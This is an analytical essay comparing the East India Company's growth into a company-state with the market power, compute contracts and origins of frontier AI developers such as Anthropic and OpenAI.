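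Company officials then used their new influence to trade on their own account without paying the duties that Indian merchants paid. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, abolished the duties for everyone, and the quarrel led to war. At Buxar in 1764, the Company defeated him together with the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. These provinces had roughly 20 million people, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily, which adds that the change was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed it. British ministers did notice, and within two years they were demanding a share, and the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year.

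### How taxes, soldiers and credit reinforced one another

Before 1765 the Company had to ship silver to India, because Indians wanted few British goods. Afterwards it could use Bengal's taxes to buy cloth there and sell it in London. It also used the taxes to pay its sepoys. Many Indian rulers paid their soldiers late, so a regular wage helped the Company recruit and keep men. By 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's regular army, according to a 2026 New York Times essay by William Dalrymple, a historian of the Company, which Internazionale published in Italian.

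Taxes came in after the harvest, but the Company had to pay its soldiers all year. Indian bankers covered the gap with loans. They also supplied *hundis*, the Indian form of the bill of exchange, so an army could march without carrying all its silver. They were willing to lend because Bengal's revenue made repayment likely and because the Company had no royal succession for rivals to fight over. Each victory brought new land to tax, or a prince who paid for protection, which gave lenders more security for the next campaign.

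Awadh's history shows how protection could turn into rule. After the Battle of Buxar, its ruler paid for Company troops to defend him. The charges rose, payments fell behind, and in 1801 the Company made a successor hand over about half his territory and disband most of his own army.

The arrangement resembles the self-renewing processes that Padgett and Powell describe, but it depended on what Bengal's farmers could pay. The Company kept collecting most of its taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed an estimated one million to ten million people. Conquest could also cost more than it earned, and the Company then needed help from London, where it had less freedom than in India.

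### Did the Crown make the Company, or did it make itself?

One view is that the Company was an arm of the Crown, because it depended on a royal charter that later governments could change or sell to someone else. In 1698 Parliament chartered a rival company in return for a loan of £2 million, and the two firms did not finish merging until 1709. The Week takes a similar view, calling the Company an instrument of the Crown and saying that firms such as the chip designer Nvidia have likewise become tools of American policy.

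The historian Philip Stern, who coined the term "company-state", disagrees. In *The Company-State* (2011), he argues that the Company was a government almost from the start, long before Plassey, and drew authority from many sources. English charters let it make laws for its settlements, but it held Madras from a local ruler and its trading privileges from Mughal emperors. Its directors could therefore appeal to one source when another became inconvenient.

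Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, extend this argument to the Dutch East and West India Companies and the Hudson's Bay Company in North America. These firms could collect taxes, try cases, mint coins and make war on non-European rulers, but merchants and investors owned them and expected a profit. Phillips and Sharman conclude that the companies were neither private businesses nor proxies for their home states. Spain and Portugal also relied on private adventurers but treated them as a temporary measure, whereas the English and Dutch let companies govern for centuries.

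Events after 1765 support Stern. The Company's right to tax Bengal came from the Mughal emperor, not from George III. When ministers suggested in 1767 that the new territory belonged to the Crown, the Company disputed it, and Parliament took £400,000 a year from the Company without settling the question. Parliament did not formally declare the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's lands until 1813. The Company's trade is better evidence for the opposing view, since Parliament could open it to competitors whenever it chose.

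The five-part test gives different results in London and in Bengal. In England the Company at least partly fails the condition about origin, because the Crown licensed it, although merchants had proposed and paid for the venture. It is better described there as a delegated power that outgrew its licence by using resources it had found elsewhere. In India its rise was a case of interstitial emergence. No Mughal official designed it or directed its staff, it had its own capital and ships, and it connected Indian weavers with buyers in Europe. Bengal's rulers came to need the silver it brought and then the troops it commanded, and eventually it replaced their government.

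The Company also changed the British state. Parliament created a new government board to supervise it, and in 1853 opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination. The next year, the Northcote–Trevelyan report recommended examinations for the civil service in Britain. Charles Trevelyan, who co-wrote it, had begun his career as a Company official in India.

### How Parliament took control

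Investors expected too much from Bengal's taxes. Shareholders voted themselves dividends of up to 12.5 per cent while the costs of the army rose and the famine reduced what farmers could pay. Company officials in Bengal were sending their private fortunes home by paying cash into the Company's treasury there in return for bills that the London office had to honour. The Company also had large stocks of unsold tea in its warehouses. In June 1772 a London banker, Alexander Fordyce, fled to France after losing heavily on a bet that Company shares would fall. Banks failed, credit became scarce, and the Bank of England would not lend the Company as much as it needed.

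The directors asked the government for help. The government could hardly let the Company fail, because it paid large customs duties and many politicians owned its shares. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and limited its dividend until it had repaid the money. Parliament also let it send tea directly to the American colonies, and that December protesters in Boston threw a shipment into the harbour. The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about government and revenue.

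The Act worked badly. Three of the councillors opposed the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, and in 1780 he wounded one of them, Philip Francis, in a duel. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to hand the Company's government to commissioners appointed by Parliament. The Company campaigned against his bill, and George III had the House of Lords reject it. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 was gentler, but it began the Company's subordination by giving ministers control of policy. A new Board of Control could direct the Company's civil, military and tax affairs, while the directors kept their trade and the right to appoint most officials.

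Parliament then put Hastings on trial. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, called the Company a state disguised as a merchant and accused Hastings of extortion and corruption. The trial opened on 13 February 1788 before about 170 lords and lasted seven years (Chadwick 2015, *Sandwiches at an Impeachment*). The lords acquitted him in 1795. Dalrymple calls the impeachment the first step in bringing the Company under control, but Parliament had already passed the Acts of 1773 and 1784 by then. The trial mattered more for establishing that officials in India might have to answer in London for their conduct.

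Next the Company lost its monopoly. Adam Smith had argued in 1776 that rule by a company of merchants was perhaps "the worst of all governments for any country whatever", because a ruler gains when the country prospers, whereas a merchant gains by buying its goods cheaply. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, applies Smith's criticism to OpenAI and the largest technology firms. Merchants and manufacturers outside London simply wanted to trade with India themselves. Parliament opened that trade to them in 1813 and the China trade in 1833, when it also told the Company to close its commercial business. The Company now governed India under ministers' supervision and paid its shareholders a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes. According to Talking Points Memo, shareholders still took the profits but the British government decided policy.

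In May 1857, sepoys mutinied at Meerut, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Parliament blamed the Company and passed the Government of India Act on 2 August 1858. On 1 November the Crown took over the Company's territories, army, courts and tax offices. The Company continued in name until 1874, when its shareholders received £200 for every £100 of stock.

### Why states stopped needing company-states

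Phillips and Sharman attribute both the rise and the decline of these companies to how far European states could reach. In the seventeenth century, a letter from London to Bengal took about six months, so a king could not supervise a governor there. Most rulers also could not afford to wait years for a return on ships and forts. A company could raise long-term capital from investors and provide its own protection. Its directors had trouble controlling distant agents too, but Phillips and Sharman think company-states often managed this better than royal governments. The French, Portuguese and Danish monarchies tried to copy the model but failed because they would not leave management to investors or keep investors' capital safe.

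By the late eighteenth century, governing large populations and fighting European rivals had become very expensive. European states had also learned to raise far more money and could send their own soldiers and officials overseas. *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) also argues, according to a review in Connections, that British thinkers were drawing a sharper line between public power and private trade, so critics could argue that the Company's trade belonged to the market and its government to the state. The Independent Institute's review emphasises more the growth of international law centred on states, which left no room for the separate bargains that companies had made with local rulers. Governments chartered some new companies in the nineteenth century but would no longer share the powers of war and diplomacy with them.

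The other companies fit this account fairly well. The Atlantic companies operated close enough to Europe for their home governments to draw them into wars and for private traders to compete with them, and most did not last. The Hudson's Bay Company, which was more remote, did much better. The Dutch government nationalised its East India Company in the 1790s, after war with Britain had ruined it.

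The dates are harder to explain, because ministers took control of Indian policy in 1784, when letters were still about as slow as before, and the Crown took over in 1858, several years before a working telegraph joined Britain to India. A state's reach must therefore depend more on money, troops and officials than on fast communication. That reach explains why Britain could take over, but not why it acted when it did. A shortage of cash in 1772 and a rebellion in 1857 made Parliament act. The reviewer in Connections also thinks Phillips and Sharman dismiss the French company too easily. The French company was the first to pursue territory and military power in India, which pushed the English company in the same direction, so competition changed the English firm's character as well as its running costs.

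### Are AI firms company-states?

Dalrymple argues that large technology firms have begun to resemble sovereign states. He notes that Nvidia, with about 42,000 employees, is worth more than $5 trillion, about as much as Germany produces in a year. The comparison is misleading because a firm's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while national output covers one year. The Company's spending in Britain is a better measure of its size. Dalrymple puts it at £8.5 million a year in the late eighteenth century, about a quarter of what the British government spent. His best modern example of control over a bottleneck comes from rocketry rather than AI. SpaceX launched about three-quarters of the satellites put into orbit in 2025.

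Other writers apply the comparison directly to AI developers. StratNews Global summarises *The AI Raj*, an essay in which Allison Stanger argues that AI firms are taking over state functions in information, infrastructure and money. *The Parastate*, a 2026 essay, calls frontier developers "company-states of compute". Its evidence includes their deals with national governments, their place in classified defence networks and the rules of behaviour they enforce on nearly a billion users. It also credits them with restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. This example weakens the case because Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's electricity, and the plant's owner still needed federal regulators to approve the restart.

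The most important similarity is dependence. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI firms are following the Company's path from trade to government by supplying systems to countries that cannot inspect, copy or refuse them. As these countries come to rely on the systems, the firms gain the power to set norms, and the countries eventually lose what the paper calls "cognitive sovereignty". It proposes fairer access to compute, compulsory disclosure of how models behave, and guarantees that users can move to another system. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that in a dispute over tax or regulation, the leading firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models.

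Awadh is probably the closest precedent for this worry, since its rulers came to rely on a service they could no longer replace. But the Company could enforce its demands with the same troops Awadh was paying for. An AI firm can withdraw its service, which might do serious damage, but it cannot collect taxes by force. We cannot tell from the Company's history whether dependence alone could give an AI firm lasting power over a government, because the Company always had force as well.

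The Company also resembles large technology firms in its lobbying. According to Common Dreams' report on Dalrymple's essay, about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned Company shares and around one in 20 sat on its board. The second figure cannot describe any one Parliament, since one in 20 of the eighteenth-century House of Commons' 558 members would be about 28, and the Company had only 24 directors. Dalrymple says that large technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. The Company's friends helped to defeat Fox's bill, but Pitt's Act passed the following year, so the Company's influence won it better terms but did not keep ministers out of its affairs.

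The 1773 rescue may also have a modern counterpart. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose public ownership if investors lose confidence in the two developers. No government has yet had to rescue a frontier AI developer, but the Company's case suggests that a rescue would be a good opportunity to impose conditions. Ministers had argued for years about the Company's rights and got control only once it needed their money.

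The comparison fails in four other respects, which together account for most of what made the Company a government.

- **Armies.** AI firms have no soldiers. Dalrymple accepts this but points out that in June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. He thinks this puts them in one way ahead of the Company's men. But a reserve officer takes orders from the army, whereas the Company's officers took orders from the Company.
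- **Territory.** The Company had its own courts in Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. A data centre stands on land where a government makes the law and can send in the police.
- **Taxation.** Farmers in Bengal had to pay whether or not they wanted anything from the Company. AI firms can set conditions for their users, but the usual penalty is losing an account, and a dissatisfied customer can cancel.
- **A legal monopoly.** The Company's charter made it unlawful for other English merchants to compete. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) compares the Dutch company's monopoly and military protection with Amazon's government contracts, but a government can give its next contract to a rival.

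*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues more cautiously that technology firms may lack the Company's economic and military power but arguably have greater political and cultural influence. It also says the Company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century, which is very hard to believe. Dalrymple makes the narrower claim that in 1820 the Company controlled nearly three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia.

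Dalrymple concludes from the Company's fall that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. Britain did master the Company, though it took 85 years from the first Act to Crown rule. The people of Bengal could not vote for the Parliament that removed the Company, and they exchanged one foreign ruler for another. If the parallel holds, some states can control AI firms much better than others. The United States can pass laws for the firms based there, as Britain could for the Company. A country that only buys their services is closer to the position of Awadh, although it faces no invading army.

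Phillips and Sharman's explanation is another reason for caution. Company-states flourished where their home governments could not reach, but officials in Washington can contact an AI firm in San Francisco within minutes. Governments' lack of knowledge might have some of the same effects as distance. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford researchers tracked in 2022, and the Council on Foreign Relations says that the leading developers understand the technology better than regulators do. Ministers in 1773 also knew very little about Bengal. They took charge anyway, but their ignorance probably contributed to an Act so clumsy that Parliament had to revise the system eleven years later.

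## What holds AI developers and their compute suppliers together?

Frontier AI developers rent most of their compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, from other firms. Several of these firms also invest in the developers, resell their products and compete with them. Developers therefore lack the control over their main resource that the East India Company had when it paid its soldiers out of taxes it collected itself. Here, a compute alliance means the contracts, investments and shared projects that tie AI developers to chip makers, cloud firms, financiers and governments.

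The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because it had to publish its accounts and main contracts before it went public in November 2026. Its closest rival, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed going public and has not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about its deals.

### From chips to power stations

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, called GPUs, and AMD sells competing ones. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom helps design and supply, and Amazon has a chip called Trainium. All of these companies rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, for their most advanced chips.

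Cloud firms buy the chips, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2026) puts the price of one recent Nvidia chip at $30,000 to $40,000, and a large data centre needs many thousands of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale also rent out Nvidia chips.

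Developers use this capacity to train new models and run existing ones for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A developer's demand for chips therefore depends on its research plans at least as much as on its current sales.

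Lenders help finance the chips because few firms can pay for so many at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes how they lend to a company created to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, which owes the rent but not the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, in October 2026.

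Electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so firms often measure capacity in gigawatts, each roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom, in an announcement on the website of GIC, one of its investors. Nine of the ten largest American electric utilities name data centres as a main source of growth, according to Tan and Thelen. Developers have also begun to deal directly with power suppliers. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report.

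### Why cloud firms became choke points

Tan and Thelen explain how a few companies came to own so much of this equipment. The best-known internet businesses of the 2000s and 2010s were platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, which connected buyers with sellers and owned very little. Their main resource was data, which is cheap to store, so they could add millions of users without building much. They could also move operations between countries for lower taxes or looser rules.

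Cloud computing grew out of these businesses but works differently. In the early 2000s, Amazon separated the computer systems behind its online shop into independent services, and in 2006 it began renting them to other firms. Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies followed. A price war from 2014 to 2016 drove out several competitors, and the three richest companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, pulled ahead. Renting out basic servers earned them little, so they added specialised services, including AI, which needed more expensive equipment. They invested over $200 billion in 2024 and planned to invest well over $300 billion in 2025. The Financial Times estimated that these three and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026.

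Tan and Thelen call the resulting structure "semivertical integration". A fully integrated firm would own every stage, from chips to finished software. The cloud firms own data centres and design some of their own chips, but they also buy chips from Nvidia and offer their customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They do this because the best product at any stage may soon lose its lead. When a partner is especially valuable, a cloud firm may invest in it to keep it from moving to a competitor, which explains much of the cross-ownership in the industry. Semivertical integration also makes relations between firms more equal than those between, say, Uber and its drivers. Tan and Thelen think Microsoft needs Nvidia more than Nvidia needs Microsoft.

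A choke point is a place in a network that many users have to pass through, which gives whoever controls it the power to cut them off. The cloud creates choke points because newcomers can't afford to build on the scale of existing providers, and customers who move to the cloud give up their own servers. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in December 2021, Netflix stopped working and two US airlines had to halt services. A failure in October 2025 disrupted banks, messaging services and the British government's website.

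These failures are good evidence that customers cannot replace Amazon within a day, but weaker evidence that Amazon could get what it wants by threatening to withdraw, since customers would have time to prepare for the next withdrawal. Tan and Thelen themselves cite a survey in which as many as 81 per cent of business customers used more than one cloud provider, though the three large firms together are harder to avoid than any one of them.

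Another part of their article is now out of date. In 2025 they doubted that AI had found large commercial uses, noting that OpenAI had taken in $3 billion in a year and spent $7 billion. Anthropic alone earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Demand for AI is real, but it may still be too small to pay for everything that developers and cloud firms have ordered.

### What Anthropic and its partners exchange

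Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among Anthropic's largest partners. They rent computing capacity to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keeping a fee and passing on the rest. Sales through their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Some partners also lend Anthropic money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

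Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times took most of the terms below from the prospectus. Fortune (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments and Google's stake, and the trade publication Forkast gives the figure for AMD's investment.

| Partner | What it gives Anthropic | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips; about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more on conditions | At least $110 billion by April 2036; reselling fees; notes and shares |
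| Google | TPU capacity; about $23 billion invested and $20 billion more if Anthropic meets targets | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033; reselling fees; a stake of roughly 14 per cent in June 2026 |
| Broadcom | TPU equipment on five-year leases; guarantees to lenders | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity with Nvidia chips; a $5 billion investment commitment | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033; reselling fees; shares |
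| Nvidia | A $10 billion investment commitment | Shares; chip sales to the firms that supply Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips in its data centres | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 |
| AMD | Chips from 2027; up to $5 billion of investment | Probably more than $20 billion |

Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as payment for chips or capacity. The figures for Anthropic partly support this criticism. The money that Amazon has invested or conditionally promised would cover about 30 per cent of the minimum payments under Anthropic's contract with Amazon. For Google, the share would be about 38 per cent. Most of the money for these contracts has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

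The investments have not given suppliers formal control either. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), business partners hold most of the company's Class N shares, which carry almost no voting rights. The seven founders together have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Suppliers have more influence through their contracts. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud firms can see its prices and terms and might favour their own models.

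### OpenAI's partners

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and the two firms built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained its early models. OpenAI later wanted more capacity than Microsoft was supplying and turned to other suppliers as well. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced the terms below, though later agreements may have replaced some of them.

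| Partner | What it offered OpenAI | What it was to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity and investment | About 27 per cent of the company; a share of revenue; $250 billion of further cloud purchases |
| Nvidia | Up to $100 billion of investment, in stages | Orders for at least 10 gigawatts of its systems; shares |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips; the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares | Chip orders |
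| Broadcom | Help to develop and install 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | Chip orders |
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | A reported $300 billion over about five years |

The AMD deal reversed the usual direction of investment by letting OpenAI, the customer, buy AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as it bought chips and as AMD's share price rose. AMD was trying to catch up with Nvidia, and a large order from a leading developer would help persuade other customers to buy its chips. Nvidia offered to buy shares in OpenAI, but that agreement was only a letter of intent and did not oblige either company to go ahead.

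### How large are the commitments?

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. The sale of 980 million shares raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Associated Press, 2026). Private sales to partners such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to add $26 billion, for a total of more than $107 billion (*Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, WGCU, 2026). Investors were keen to buy even though shares in other AI companies had fallen and Nvidia had just lost its chief executive.

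Ortutay also confirms that Anthropic has signed deals that require it to spend about $900 billion on compute and infrastructure. The exact figure is $900.9 billion, according to the prospectus Anthropic amended on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining commitments extend to 2045.

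Lower figures appeared earlier in the autumn. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces one of them, $518 billion over a decade, to a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters had seen. Journalists reached another, $807 billion, by adding up individual deals, including some whose final cost was uncertain. Anthropic signed new contracts during 2026, but the totals differ partly because they count different things.

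A compute commitment is hard to judge without knowing the revenue that has to pay for it. Young companies often report a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually for one month, scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $856 billion on compute through 2030, which is about 12 years of revenue at its reported run rate of about $70 billion.

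| | Compute spending | Run rate | Years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through 2030 | $856 billion | $70 billion | 12.2 |
| Anthropic, through 2030 | $451.6 billion | $81 billion | 5.6 |
| Anthropic, through 2045 | $900.9 billion | $81 billion | 11.1 |

The OpenAI result is much less certain. Axios attributed the company's run rate to unnamed people in September 2026, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. The $856 billion is a reported plan that no published prospectus confirms. Anthropic's figures describe signed obligations, which are harder to change than a plan.

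OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly, so the sum does not mean that it needs 12 years to pay. Spending the $856 billion evenly between October 2026 and the end of 2030 would take about $200 billion a year, nearly three times OpenAI's reported revenue run rate. Anthropic's commitments over the same period average about $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its run rate. Both firms also have to pay staff and other costs, so they need either much higher revenue or more money from investors and lenders.

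### How a contract binds both sides

Developers order compute years ahead because data centres take time to build and suppliers want a buyer before they begin. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more capacity than it had. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company would go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold annual growth and revenue grew only fivefold.

The contracts put much of this risk on Anthropic. It must make minimum payments to Amazon and Google even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can leave only if they seriously breach the agreement and fail to fix the breach. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these terms with those of Anthropic's own customers, who can mostly leave when they like. A deal's size is a poor guide to how binding it is. SpaceXAI's contract could be worth more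 than Google's minimum, but from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

Suppliers take on risk too, because they borrow and build in the expectation that the developer will pay. Broadcom's guarantee on the $63 billion deal, for example, requires it to cover any gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment fetches if Anthropic fails to pay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a report in Fortune. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion of the shortfall and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's largest possible loss is about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs would be harder to rent to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them.

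Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover lease payments, by issuing convertible notes. The usual interest rate is 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses its revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent, and Broadcom may be able to exchange the notes for shares at a 15 per cent discount. Broadcom therefore gets better terms when Anthropic is in trouble, but it also has more to lose if Anthropic fails.

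The bankers who lent to Edward III were in a similar position, since they could lose everything he already owed them if they refused him a new loan. But Anthropic, unlike a king, is subject to the courts, so creditors could force it into bankruptcy and take over its contracts or assets. They would probably prefer to renegotiate, because a bankrupt developer would leave them with data centres to fill and many used chips to sell.

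Developers also depend on their suppliers' lenders. Anthropic warns that some suppliers need outside finance to buy chips, and that if that finance becomes scarce, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, thinks supplier guarantees may make individual loans safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The failure of one large developer could then harm banks and investors that had never dealt with it directly.

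The share sale gives Anthropic a way to loosen these ties. The company says the proceeds could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of finance. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it also plans to set up its own data centres. If it does, it will depend less on cloud firms but just as much on chip makers and power suppliers.

### Why market value is not like GDP

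Dalrymple compared Nvidia's market value, which is a stock, with Germany's yearly output, or gross domestic product (GDP), which is a flow. A stock is an amount at one moment, like the price of a house, and a flow is an amount per year, like a salary. A woman with a $500,000 house is not necessarily five times as rich as a neighbour who earns $100,000 a year, since the neighbour may own a house too. A country's assets, including its land, buildings and companies, are also worth far more than its yearly output.

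Market values can change quickly without any change in production. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, which added about $250 billion to a value of $1.5 trillion. The total also depends on which shares people count. Observer valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, counting only the shares outstanding after the sale. At $83 the same method gives roughly $1.1 trillion, so the $1.5 trillion figure probably includes shares that employees and lenders are entitled to receive later.

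A fairer comparison would use a firm's value added, which is roughly its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. That leaves about $7 billion before subtracting its other purchases, or less than $15 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue has grown since, but on these figures its yearly value added was no more than about 1 per cent of its market value.

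Market value still matters for a firm's power, because it helps determine how much money the firm can raise. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion by selling less than a tenth of its shares. However, it cannot sell more shares whenever it likes, because investors may not want to buy them, whereas a government can collect taxes every year.

### One network or several?

Rival developers share many partners. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI rents chips to it, although their Gemini and Grok models compete with Claude. TSMC makes most of the industry's best chips, so a long interruption at its factories would hurt almost every developer, regardless of its contracts.

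The suppliers do not form clear camps either. In May 2026 the research firm IDC (2026) took Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI as a sign that Google's and Amazon's chips were not close to displacing Nvidia's. The prospectus is evidence against this, since Google's TPUs account for about half the value of the deals that Tom's Hardware added up. But Anthropic also uses Nvidia, AMD and Amazon chips. Using several kinds lets it bargain with suppliers, much as medieval merchants bargained with several lords, although its minimum payments make switching harder.

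In this account, a power network must be able to coordinate action as well as share resources. The Medici's supporters had few ties to one another, but the family could mobilise them through marriage, business and favours. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are similarly central in AI, but none of them can tell both OpenAI and Anthropic what to do, and each has reasons to help one developer against another.

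These companies do cooperate when they share an interest. Google, Microsoft, Meta, AMD, Intel and Broadcom formed a consortium to develop a common standard for connecting AI chips, and left out Nvidia, whose own technology dominates. Cloud firms also work together on software standards that let customers run the same programs on different clouds. These agreements resemble the Hansa's joint blockades more than a permanent government, because members cooperate on one problem and still compete elsewhere.

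AI developers and their compute suppliers are therefore better described as one supply network containing several overlapping alliances. A shortage of chips or credit could spread through all of them, but a developer in a dispute with a government could not count on the others for help. Officials could try to restrain every developer by putting pressure on their shared suppliers. If they fell out with a single developer, they could take their business to another.

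## Did AI firms grow in a gap, or did states and older firms raise them?

The cloud firms that now rent computing capacity to frontier AI developers also financed them when they were small, and Google bought one. This makes it doubtful that the developers grew between institutions. They may instead be new branches of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, or products of public research and industrial policy. The answer affects whether they meet the conditions about origin, means and reach in the five-part test.

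### How three developers began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with early money from American technology investors. Google bought it in 2014, before it had much to sell. DeepMind's leaders later asked for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI laboratories.

OpenAI began in December 2015, partly because its founders did not want Google to dominate the field. Its founding statement (OpenAI, 2015) described a non-profit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish and would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its donors included Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Fortune (2015) noted that Amazon's cloud business was also a donor. The donors committed $1 billion, but the laboratory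 expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, finds no discernible business model at that stage.

This plan lasted just over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. It created a company that could take money from investors, but the non-profit controlled that company and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft agreed that July to invest $1 billion. In October Altman forecast that OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Fortune, 2019). By December 2024 OpenAI again needed more money than it had imagined, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission and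 consider interests beyond those of shareholders, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Its first large investors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency businesses supplied most of a $580 million investment round in 2022. Those businesses went bankrupt that November. Google invested around the same time, and in September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion.

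### What no government supervised

In 2015 a laboratory in California or London could train any model it could afford without a regulator's approval. It had to follow privacy and copyright law like other firms, but no agency had specific authority over training. In October 2023 the United States first told developers of very large models to report on their training and safety tests, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, call the act the world's first comprehensive AI law. They add that OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training data of GPT-4, which makes outside oversight harder. Still, the gap was never complete. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to force ChatGPT offline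 there for about a month.

Public bodies also lacked the computing power to compete. In 2015 Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* still named MIT and Stanford alongside Google and Facebook as leaders in AI. By 2019 the costs had outgrown even what OpenAI's wealthy donors had planned for, so a university department had little chance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US government put about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out defence research and counts private spending on much besides research, but correcting for both would probably not come close to closing it.

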